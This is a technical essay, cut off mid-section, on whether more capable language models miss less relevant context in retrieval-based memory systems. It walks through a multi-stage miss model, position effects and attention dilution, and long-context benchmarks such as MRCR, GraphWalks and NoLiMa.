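# Will more capable language models miss less of the context that matters? Consequences for retrieval-based memory

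## What it means to miss context that matters

Retrieval-based memory gives a language model information from outside the current conversation. Software stores notes, documents or past conversations, searches them when a request comes in, and gives the model a selection. It exists because a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless software supplies the text again, and because a model can take in only so much text at once. A miss occurs when information that would have changed the correct answer or action (relevant context) exists but has no effect on what the model produces, and it can go unnoticed. Many people who build these systems expect misses to become rare as models improve.

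*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a typical miss. A user asks an assistant to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy, and the memory software stores the allergy. In a later session, the user asks for a Thai dish to try, and the assistant recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

Suppose the later request, four months on, is for a restaurant booking. The allergy can be lost at several points. The software may never have saved it, because the job that day was the email and the allergy was a detail in it. Or it may have saved a shortened version. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becoming "allergic to peanuts", a change that could determine whether someone asks the kitchen about peanuts or chooses another restaurant. The note may be intact but never searched for, because "book a table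 for four on Friday" doesn't mention diet. A search may rank the allergy fourteenth, below the user's liking for window seats and ramen, when only ten items are passed to the model. The note may reach the model but have no effect, as one line among several thousand words. Or the model may register the allergy and still book a satay restaurant. All these failures look the same to the user, who gets a table at an unsuitable restaurant.

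### Tokens, windows and the memory loop

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own reply. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to "working memory", as distinct from the text the model was trained on. The largest windows now hold about a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists that figure for most of its recent models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a million is about 2,500. Someone who exchanges 5,000 tokens a day with an assistant would fill a million-token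 window in 200 days, and an agent that reads code and log files can fill it much sooner.

Attention lets one part of the input affect how the model processes another. For each token, the model computes a score against every token before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. The weight on token i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all the tokens in view, so tokens compete for weight. If "peanut" scores 10 points above every other token, it gets about 96% of the weight among a thousand other tokens, but only about 2% among a million. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls this "attentional dilution". Dilution doesn't set a fixed limit, because a real model runs many such comparisons in each of many layers, and training can teach it to score the right token even higher. Still,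 Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, and tests that hide a fact in long filler text measure the size of that drop.

A long window is not yet a memory. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, keep the two apart: the number of tokens within reach is a property of the model, while the survival of information from one session to the next is a property of the whole system. A system with a huge window may start every session blank. Memory comes from a loop around the model, which saves something from a conversation, searches the saved items when a new request arrives, inserts the results into the window and lets the model answer. The software that runs this loop is the memory layer. Within it, the retriever picks items for a given query, and the reader is the language model that answers from whatever is in its window. Du writes the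 loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π produces an action a from the current input x, the goals g and what the function R retrieves from the memory M. The function U then updates the memory using the input, the action, and any feedback o or reward r. A new model replaces π. Whether it also changes R and U depends on what does the retrieving and writing, and much of the disagreement about the future of memory layers is about this question.

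### The assumption that misses will fade

The strongest version of the argument is that language models have improved at nearly everything anyone has measured, and picking out the context that matters is a skill like any other, so they will improve at that too. On this view, misses will become less common, and the systems designers build to compensate for them will prove to be wasted work and may even limit better models. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), a developer's essay on the code that surrounds a model (the "harness"), predicts that almost all such code will "dissolve into the next generation of models", including the routines that summarise earlier text when a context window fills up.

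Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives three examples of newer Claude models managing limited context better than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long jobs too early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers built resets that cleared the window and restarted the model. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and the resets were no longer needed. On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find information on the web, Anthropic let each model summarise its own earlier work. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much summarising it was allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. In the game Pokémon, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files of notes after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files organised in folders, including a list of lessons from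 its own failures, and had won three gym badges.

The Pokémon story is an anecdote, but it is direct evidence of what a model chooses to save. The BrowseComp scores are less clear evidence, because an agent that searches and reasons better will score higher whatever it keeps in its summaries. The models also differ in size, since the 43% score came from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line and the 68% score from the larger Opus line.

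Anthropic's engineers have also found that some parts of a harness remain useful as models improve. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), an engineer describes cutting a coding harness back radically and failing to match its old performance, then having more success removing one component at a time. The engineer was able to remove the resets and, with Opus 4.6, the division of the work into short sprints. The planning component stayed because the model attempted less without it. A separate evaluating component was still worth using on tasks at the edge of what the model could manage alone. Claude's Projects feature also still uses retrieval to load only the relevant part of a user's material, even though the product has context windows of up to a million tokens.

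Du takes nearly the opposite view to the essay, arguing that whether an agent has memory often matters more than which underlying model it uses. In one of Du's examples, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, progressed through the game's technology milestones 15.3 times more slowly without its library of saved skills. That is a good reason to have a store, but it doesn't settle the point in dispute, which is whether a better model would work better with an elaborate store or a plain one.

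### Five factors

Whether better models cure misses depends on where the misses happen. Five things must go right in order before a stored fact does its work, and the chance that all of them do is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(fact shapes the answer) = P(saved) × P(searched for | saved) × P(returned | searched for) × P(found in the window | returned) × P(used correctly | found)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor covers only the facts that passed the previous stage, so the formula doesn't assume the stages are independent. "Saved" means saved with the details that matter, including "deathly". The figures below are invented.

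| Stage | Chance | Facts remaining | Chance with a near-perfect reader | Facts remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | 0.95 | 95% | 0.95 | 95% |
| Searched for | 0.90 | 86% | 0.90 | 86% |
| Returned | 0.85 | 73% | 0.85 | 73% |
| Found in the window | 0.98 | 71% | 0.999 | 73% |
| Used correctly | 0.95 | 68% | 0.999 | 73% |

In the first case, the system misses about 32% of relevant facts, although no single stage fails more than 15% of the time. Replacing the reader with a far better model raises both of the reader's factors to 0.999, but the system still misses about 27%, or roughly 85% of what it missed before. The reader can't use notes that never reach it, and the other three factors still multiply to about 0.73 (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85).

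Only the last two factors apply to a model that reads the whole history. It misses 7% of relevant facts with the first set of figures and 0.2% with the improved set. The assumption looks most plausible in this case, provided the history fits in the window and the 0.98 still holds when the model must find the allergy among a million tokens instead of a handful of retrieved notes.

A better model can also write the notes and search queries, and then all five factors may rise. Garg and colleagues tested part of this by putting stronger models inside four open-source memory systems while keeping the answering model fixed. They found little improvement and in several cases a decline, and they suspect that the stronger models wrote wordier notes, which cluttered the context window. Their test used fixed memory designs and synthetic conversations, so it is compatible with the Pokémon result, where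 the agent chose its own files and folders and the stronger model kept better notes. Skill can reduce the difficulty of choosing what to save but can't remove it, because Claude has to decide "what’s worth remembering before it knows what’s next", as Anthropic puts it in introducing a post on agent memory.

Few studies measure the factors separately, and those that do divide the chain at different points. Garg and colleagues come closest to covering the full sequence. They use a second model to check, in turn, whether the fact is in the store, whether its critical details survived, whether the search returned it, and whether the answer used it. But their software runs a search for every question, which fixes the "searched for" factor at 1. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) divides the chain more coarsely. It counts a wrong answer as a retrieval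 failure if the system did not return enough information, and as a utilisation failure if the system returned at least one relevant memory. If a question needs two memories and the system returns only one of them, a wrong answer seems to fit both descriptions.

To find the causes of failures, Feng and colleagues wrote a direct question ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and a scenario where the preference should matter but isn't mentioned, for each of 1,000 preferences of invented users. With the small model GPT-4o mini as reader, Mem0, which stores short extracted facts, passed the question but failed the scenario in 722 cases. The team reran each of these cases with the original conversation in the context window, and again with the preference stated outright. They attributed the failure to retrieval if the conversation was enough to fix the answer (30.7% of cases), to comprehension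 if only the plain statement was enough (53.0%), and to application if neither was (16.2%).

This appears to support the assumption, since the method attributes more than two-thirds of the failures to a reader from 2024. However, the 722 cases include only preferences that the system could recall on request, so they exclude facts it never saved. The search may also have failed in cases where the original conversation did not help, but the method counts these only as comprehension failures.

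The same experiments do show readers improving. Among models that read the entire history, the share of recalled preferences that also shaped behaviour was 16% for GPT-4o mini, 32% for GPT-4o, 57% for Gemini 3.1 Flash and about two-thirds for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The histories averaged only about 30,000 tokens, so all of them fitted easily in the models' context windows. But a single figure for any stage hides large differences between kinds of fact. Gemini 3.1 Flash could recall 99.5% of preferences that users had stated outright, but only 56.1% of those that came up as a side detail of another task, as the allergy in the email did.

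### Three meanings of "reliably"

The prediction that better models will reliably find the context that matters may mean only that each new model will miss less than the last. This version is the easiest to support, because it can be tested by running successive models on the same test and comparing the results. The fall from 32% to 27% in the invented example would satisfy it, even though the newer model could still miss a user's allergy.

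An average cannot establish the stronger claim that misses will be rare on every kind of task. In Garg and colleagues' tests, StructMem, a system that stores facts as a network of linked entities, did well on chains of cause and effect but very poorly when it had to retrieve several preferences that were all true at once. Mem0 showed the reverse pattern. Feng and colleagues found that recall differed little between types of preference, but that the systems acted on health and medical preferences least often.

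The most demanding version of the claim is that misses will be rare enough for people to stop checking. How rare that is depends on the stakes and on how often a system uses its memory. At 20 uses a week, a 1% miss rate means about ten misses a year. Du contrasts a casual recipe recommender with a medical triage agent, for which missing one allergy record could be life-threatening. Capability trends are of limited help here because they often track a much lower standard of reliability. Chen and colleagues describe one popular measure, the time horizon, as the length of task an agent can complete at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. Even if that length doubles, we still don't know what length of task the agent can complete 99.9% of the time. Misses are also hard to count once a system is in use because they produce no error message. A booking that overlooks relevant context still goes through,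 with a normal confirmation.

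## Finding a stated fact in a long input

The assumption that better models miss less should be most reliable when the fact is already in the context window and the model only has to find it. This case is also the easiest to study, because researchers can control where the fact appears and how much other text surrounds it. They usually run a needle test, in which they hide one or more facts (the needles) in long filler text and ask the model for them. In most of these tests the question repeats words from the needle, so the model can match strings without judging what is relevant. Tests that remove the shared wording, such as NoLiMa and Chroma's, are harder.

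### Lost in the middle

Early long-window models could miss a fact in a text only a few pages long. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each presented with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. A reply counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The researchers then changed only the position of the answer passage, so a model that used its whole input equally well would have scored the same at every position.

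Accuracy was highest when the answer passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. This position effect, a change in accuracy caused only by where a fact appears, could lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by more than 20%. The model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the correct passage. With no passages, it answered 56.1% from what it had learned in training, which is its closed-book score. When it had 20 or 30 passages and the answer was in the middle, its accuracy could fall below that closed-book score.

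Twenty passages of at most 100 tokens come to about 2,000 tokens, or five pages by Anthropic's estimate. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a context window four times as long, but the two versions performed almost the same on inputs that fit in both windows.

Answering a question from Wikipedia passages takes some understanding as well as lookup, so the researchers built a second test that required only an exact match. The input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the identifier paired with a given key. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. The long-window GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in a list of 300. When the researchers put the key before the list as well as after it, the same model scored 100%. With the key only at the end, a model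 that processes text from left to right goes through the whole list before it reaches the key. The same change made little difference to results on the Wikipedia questions.

The curve also varied with model size. Among the Llama 2 models, the smallest (7 billion parameters) did better only when the fact was near the end of the input, while the 13-billion and 70-billion versions had the U shape. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-input tests, later extended the position experiments to 128,000 tokens by placing the needle at six evenly spaced depths. Most models did better with text near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with a needle in the middle than with one at the start. Designers who put a user's most important notes at the top of the window to keep them out of the middle are therefore relying on a result from certain models at certain input lengths, which may not hold for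 the model they are using.

### Where position effects come from

Three features of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could produce these patterns.

One is the causal mask, a rule that lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Early tokens are therefore visible to more of the text. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token input spread its attention evenly over everything it could see. The first token would receive all of its own attention, half of the second token's, a third of the third's and so on:

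1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

The 500th token would receive about 0.7 in total and the last token 0.001. Each further layer repeats this process on the previous layer's output, so information from the start of the text has many more routes to the end, where the model writes its answer. Trained models don't spread attention evenly, but training has to counteract this bias toward the start when the start isn't more important.

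Position encoding, however, puts distant matches at a disadvantage. Attention has no built-in measure of how far apart two tokens are, so designers add one. Many models use rotary position encoding, which divides the vectors that attention compares into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate faster than others. For neighbouring tokens, the angles are almost the same, so a good match still gets a high score. When the tokens are far apart, the fast pairs point in unrelated directions and their contributions tend to cancel out, so an equally good match tends to score lower.

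Rotary encoding can't be the whole explanation. MPT-30B also had a U-shaped curve in the Wikipedia experiment, and it uses a different scheme called ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. Both schemes favour nearby text, though, so the experiment doesn't rule out position encoding in general as the cause.

The remaining candidate is the dilution of attention described earlier. Suppose one token scores D points above n − 1 others, which all have equal scores. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so we can set the common score to 0. Each of the other tokens then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the total, and the relevant token contributes e^D. Its weight is

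w = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

Solving for D gives the lead that the token needs to keep a given weight:

D = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

Only the first term depends on the length of the input. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens raises it by ln(999,999 / 999), or about 6.9. To keep 90% of the weight, the relevant token needs a lead of about 9.1 points in the shorter input and 16.0 in the longer one. The increase is logarithmic, so each doubling of the input adds only 0.69 points, and going from a million tokens to ten million adds 2.3.

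In real text, the other tokens don't all have equal scores. If seven rivals score just one point below the right token, the right token's share is 1 / (1 + 7e⁻¹), or about 28%, even if the rest of the input gets no weight. Raising all eight scores together leaves that share unchanged, so the model has to score the right token further above its rivals. A gap of four points would bring the share up to about 89%. Long inputs tend to contain more near-matches, which makes this harder in a way the simple formula leaves out.

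Testing models without a causal mask is one way to separate these causes. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, whose encoder (the component that reads the input before another component writes the answer) lets every token attend to every other. On inputs no longer than its 2,048-token training sequences, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions. The U shape appeared on longer inputs.

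Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Prefilling-dLLM*, found a different pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a blank response and fills in the words over several passes, attending in both directions. Dream-7B had a training length of about 2,000 tokens, but with a method that rescales its position encoding, it answered perfectly at all ten tested positions up to 4,000 tokens. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, it increasingly favoured passages close to the response, with no recovery for passages at the beginning.

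Dream-7B's results fit the explanation that the causal mask gives early text an advantage and position encoding gives nearby text one. Flan-UL2's results don't, since its encoder has no causal mask and early text still had an advantage on long inputs. The Dream-7B test also used only 30 samples at each position. In both experiments, position had little or no effect within the length the model was trained on and a growing effect beyond it, which suggests that training on longer text might fix much of the problem.

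### What training can offset

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese company Tencent, tracked this kind of training in a large model, Hunyuan-A13B. The team extended the model's window from about 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by training it on another 200 billion tokens. Documents longer than 32,000 tokens made up three-quarters of the text. The team also raised the base frequency, the setting that controls rotary encoding's speeds, from 500,000 to 2 million. A higher base slows most of the rotations, so a given distance disturbs a match less.

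The needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. The researchers checked whether the model could reproduce it and also measured the model's perplexity on the correct answer. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 100%, and 2 if it gives each of them 50%, so lower is better. On inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was especially high when the needle was between 30% and 80% of the way through, but it fell substantially in that region as training went on. Liang and colleagues describe the weakness as effectively alleviated, but don't claim that it disappeared.

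Another of their experiments comes close to isolating dilution. The researchers fixed the amount of text after the needle, at 16,000 tokens in one version, and added increasing amounts of text before it. The distance from the needle to the answer stayed the same, so rotary encoding treated the match the same way, but more tokens competed for attention. Before the extra training, perplexity rose as the competing text grew, but afterwards it hardly changed. Part of the original rise may have come from inputs longer than the model had ever seen, but the result is good evidence that training can teach a model to give the right tokens a larger lead. The experiment covers only part of the range of input lengths that matters now. By the formula above, going from 64,000 to a million tokens requires a lead about 2.7 points larger.

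Training seems to achieve this mainly by strengthening existing parts of the model. A model's attention runs in many parallel units called heads, and those that specialise in copying tokens from the input into the answer are called retrieval heads. The team scored Hunyuan's heads by how often they did this. Of the 30 highest-scoring heads before the extra training, 24 were still in the top 30 after 20 billion tokens, and from then on at least 28 of the 30 stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next. The number of retrieval heads grew, and the average score of the original ones rose.

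So all three causes look at least partly correctable. Designers can change the position encoding directly. They usually keep the causal mask, but training can adjust a model's weights to compensate for it and to produce the larger score gaps that long inputs require. This takes a lot of training. Hunyuan's perplexity stopped improving only after about 150 billion tokens, whereas earlier academic studies had typically used a few tens of billions at most. A company that wants a model to be good at long inputs has to spend money specifically on this training, and some models may get less of it than others.

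The same study shows how a simple needle test can mislead. Hunyuan's needle score was nearly perfect after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100% beyond 50 billion, while perplexity was still falling. The researchers call this "deceptive saturation". They also ran part of RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024), a set of synthetic tests that includes finding several needles and answering questions among distractors. On the question-answering part, at lengths between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, the model's score rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 after 100 billion tokens. Even at that peak, the model failed about a fifth of the questions with three attempts at each, although its single-needle score had been perfect for some time.

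Liang and colleagues also argue that perplexity predicts performance on harder tests better than the needle score does. The evidence for this is weak because the average correlations are close (0.82 for perplexity and 0.75 for the needle score) and come from only six checkpoints.

### From one needle to eight

Google researchers report in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions with high accuracy wherever the relevant document was in the input, with no drop in the middle, even when the input nearly filled the context window. For a single, plainly stated fact, this is the result we would expect if more capable models miss less. It also means that single-needle tests can no longer distinguish leading models, and companies now report harder tests.

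The best known is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), which Vodrahalli and colleagues introduced in 2024. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. The user repeats some requests word for word, so the conversation might contain eight different poems about tapirs, which are the needles in the eight-needle version. At the end, the user asks for an exact copy of, say, the third poem. Finding poems about tapirs is easy, but the model must also track their order and copy one without mixing in lines from the others. An assistant faces the same problem when a user who has turned down several restaurants asks to go back to the third one.

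In OpenAI's public version, software rates the similarity between the model's copy and the original from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't begin with the required random code scores 0. The reported percentage is the average of these scores, so 96% does not mean that 96% of the answers were right. A poem with one wrong line earns most of the credit. A model that copied one of the eight poems at random would get full marks about one time in eight.

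The table gives scores on MRCR v2, the second version of the test, with eight needles. K stands for a thousand tokens and M for a million.

| Publisher of the scores | Model | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% (128K) | 26.3% (1M) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (128K) | 26.3% (1M) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
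| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| AllThings.How | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256K) | 78.3% (1M) |
| AllThings.How | Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256K) | 32.2% (1M) |

The Google and OpenAI scores come from different versions of the test, so models can be compared only within one publisher's rows. Google's table gives Opus 4.6 a score of 84.0% at 128K, while the table above gives it 91.9% at twice that length. Doubling the input is unlikely to have made the task easier, so the two tests or their settings must differ. Even a single company's figures can vary with the set-up. AIgazine reports two scores for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, 78.3% and 76.0%, from different configurations. Older scores are also hard to compare with newer ones because Google has moved to the harder eight-needle variant, as the trade publication R&D World points out.

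OpenAI's two models show the clearest gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell almost 18 points from the shorter range to the longer one, while GPT-6 Astra's fell fewer than four. In the longer range, Sol was 26.2 points short of a perfect score and Astra was 3.7 points short. The developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties with long inputs. That seems close to true for copying the right one of several similar texts.

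Google's two models show that a model can improve a great deal elsewhere without getting better at the longest inputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the newer model raised its predecessor's score from 31.1% to 77.1% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and from 59.2% to 85.9% on BrowseComp. On MRCR, it gained almost eight points at 128K tokens. At a million tokens, it matched the older model's score to the first decimal place, and that score was only about twice what copying a poem at random would earn. The newer model builds on the older one. The pattern would fit the Hunyuan study if the extra training concentrated on reasoning and didn't address very long text, but Google's page does not describe the training in enough detail to check.

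Claude models first improved sharply at finding stated facts in long inputs, then got worse. Dubach's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives scores of 18.5% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 76% for the larger Opus 4.6. The next model, Opus 4.7, fell short of a perfect score by three times as much as Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, and by five times as much at 256K. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives the same figures and advises teams that run retrieval systems or research agents over large documents to test both models before switching.

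Opus 4.7 got worse at this kind of lookup but better at coding. AllThings.How, citing Anthropic's system card (the report a company publishes on a model's abilities and risks), lists a rise from 80.8% to 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 53.4% to 64.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. BrowseComp fell slightly, from 83.7% to 79.3%. A team that upgraded because of the coding scores would have got a model that was much worse at lookup. This counts against even the weakest form of the assumption, that each new model will miss less than the last. However, it is one reversal on one test, and the scores alone don't explain it. The new model may have had less training on long conversations full of near-duplicates, or it may have approached the copying task differently.

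### Following links across the input

In MRCR the model must find one item, but in GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025 with its GPT-4.1 models, it must find a whole set, sometimes in several steps. The input is a long list of one-way links between nodes named with random strings of digits and letters. In the "parents" task, the model must find every node that links to a given node. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it starts at one node, follows all the links from there, then all the links from the nodes it has reached, and so on for a set number of steps. It then lists the nodes at exactly that depth.

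The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the listed nodes that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct nodes that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are ten correct nodes and the model lists eight, of which seven are right, precision is 87.5%, recall is 70% and F1 is about 78%. Leaving out a correct node lowers the score even if every listed node is right. This makes GraphWalks closer to some memory tasks than a test with a single answer is. For example, an assistant booking dinner for a group needs to know everyone's allergies.

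These scores come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports GraphWalks scores only for Mythos 5. Fable 5 runs with safeguards that pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8.

| F1 score | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256K | 90.1 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.96 |
| Parents, 1M | 58.5 | 83.3 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
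| BFS, 256K | 73.7 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 91.1 |
| BFS, 1M | 45.4 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 79.4 |

Mythos 5 had the best score in every row. On the parents task at 256K tokens, its only error was omitting one node on one problem, which it did in four of the five runs. At a million tokens, it fell 2.5 points short of a perfect score on that task. That shortfall was about sixty times as large as the one at 256K, for roughly four times as much text. A near-perfect score at one length is therefore weak evidence of the error rate at a much greater length.

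The BFS task is harder because a model that misses a node at one step never follows the links from it. If a model found 95% of the nodes at each step and never recovered a missed branch, it would have about 86% of them after three steps (0.95³). The task needs no judgement about relevance, since all the links are in the window and every match is exact. Mythos 5 still scored 18 points lower on it than on the parents task at a million tokens.

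Google DeepMind publishes BFS scores for newer models on inputs from 256K to 1M tokens. Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.2%. The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 96.2%, and Gemini 4 Neon, released about three weeks later, scored 95.2%. Among other companies' models, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 80.1%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%. Google's tables don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Carbon's score is much higher than one would have predicted from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 26.3% on MRCR at a million tokens, even allowing for the difference between the tests.

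GPT-6 Astra's results show why one long-input test can't replace all the others. It scored close to perfect on OpenAI's MRCR at up to a million tokens, but it missed much more on the BFS task in Google's table, where it had to follow links. The two tests' input lengths overlap, so length alone can't explain the gap. In a memory system, Astra's strength would help with copying one past message, but tracing a decision back through several old conversations is more like the BFS task.

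Claude's scores in Google's table can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic uses its own version of GraphWalks. Fable 5.1 scored lower in Google's table than Mythos 5 did in either of Anthropic's BFS tests, but this doesn't show a decline. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic explains that the original scoring gave 0 to a model that correctly returned an empty list, and that its own version gives full marks. Anthropic also rewrote the BFS instruction, because the original didn't make clear whether to list only the nodes at exactly the given depth or all the nodes up to it, and models had differed in which they listed. Both changes could raise a score without any improvement in the model. Outsiders also can't rerun Anthropic's million-token tests through its public service, because the problems exceed the service's limit.

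Companies' choice of tests makes progress harder to track. The long-context section of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card includes GraphWalks but not MRCR, and the equivalent section for Fable 5.1 includes neither. Anthropic instead uses ProgramBench, where the model gets a finished program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% and Fable 5 scored 86.3%. Anthropic reasonably defends this choice by saying that the test uses the full million-token window and resembles practical work. But a model can fail it through poor programming or do well despite overlooking some of its input, so the score is not enough to tell whether the fall in lookup accuracy between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 has been reversed.

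Models have become much better at finding stated facts since GPT-3.5 Turbo missed answers among twenty short passages. GPT-6 Astra can pick out the right one of eight similar texts from hundreds of thousands of tokens with few errors. But not every release has brought an improvement. Opus 4.7 scored better on coding but not on lookup, so a team that changes the reader model in its memory system should test lookup at the input lengths it actually uses.

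## Recognising relevance and combining scattered facts

A lookup test specifies what the model must find, such as the third poem about tapirs or every node that links to a given one. People who use an assistant with a memory rarely specify which facts it should look for, so a model that can repeat a fact on request may still overlook it when it matters.

A model may miss a relevant fact because it shares no words with the request. If a user who once wrote "I've carried an EpiPen since that satay in Leeds" asks for a Thai restaurant, the model has to know what an EpiPen is for and what satay sauce contains. The model may also confuse similar passages. Suppose a user has written that Priya can't eat shellfish, that Priya's brother can't eat gluten and that Priya used to avoid dairy, and then asks what Priya can't eat. Some answers need many facts. If the user asks how many of twenty guests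 have dropped out, overlooking one message makes the count wrong. Facts also change, and an update may depend on an earlier message. If the user books a table for seven o'clock, moves it to eight and then writes "make it half an hour earlier", the model needs both of the last two messages to work out that the booking is for 7:30.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a needle test that removes the wording shared by the question and the needle. One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and infer that someone who lives beside it has been to the city. Harder questions add another link, for example by asking about the country. The filler is random extracts from books.

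The team tested 13 models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. Most did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 scored less than half of their short-input scores. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Models that reasoned step by step before answering also declined. Adding a sentence that repeated a word from the question without answering it made the test even harder.

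The researchers attribute the decline to attention, which has fewer cues for finding the relevant text when no words match. The formula for dilution in the previous section shows why length would matter more in that case. Suppose a word-for-word match gives the right token a score 12 points higher than every other token's, and a looser association gives it a score 8 points higher (both figures are invented). Among 1,000 tokens, the exact match gets 99% of the weight and the association gets 75%. Among 32,000 tokens, the exact match still gets 84%, but the association gets less than 9%.

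Later results show progress, at least among large models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) scored about 80% at 32,000 tokens, ten points above GPT-4o. Small models remain weak. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and the smaller Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The same two models scored 77.0% and 75.4% at 32,000 tokens on a question-answering task from RULER, where questions and documents usually share wording. A team that chose a small model based on ordinary question-answering scores could therefore badly overestimate how well the model notices relevant facts that are worded differently from the question, such as a mention of an EpiPen.

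The same paper proposes adjusting rotary position encoding to suit the question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 32.9% to 54.9% at 8,000 tokens, with a smaller gain at 32,000 tokens, from 17.2% to 29.1%. Part of the weakness therefore comes from how the model handles distance, not from a lack of knowledge about museums.

However, NoLiMa also tests knowledge. Chroma, a company that sells a database for retrieval systems, calculates that 72.4% of NoLiMa's needle-question pairs depend on outside facts, such as where a museum is. A wrong answer may mean that the model overlooked the needle or that it had never learned the fact. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the test to help distinguish these causes. It requires the model to cite the sentence it relied on, and some inputs contain a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, so the model can't answer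 from its training alone.

### Context Rot

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tries to vary one thing at a time in tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3. Chroma has a commercial interest in the finding that long inputs are unreliable, but it published the code, so others can repeat the experiments.

Chroma used embeddings to vary how closely a question resembles its answer. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two embeddings and is 1 when they point the same way. Chroma wrote eight needles that answer the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", with similarities to the question from 0.445 to 0.775, and did the same for a question about research papers. It placed each needle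 at 11 positions in inputs of eight different lengths.

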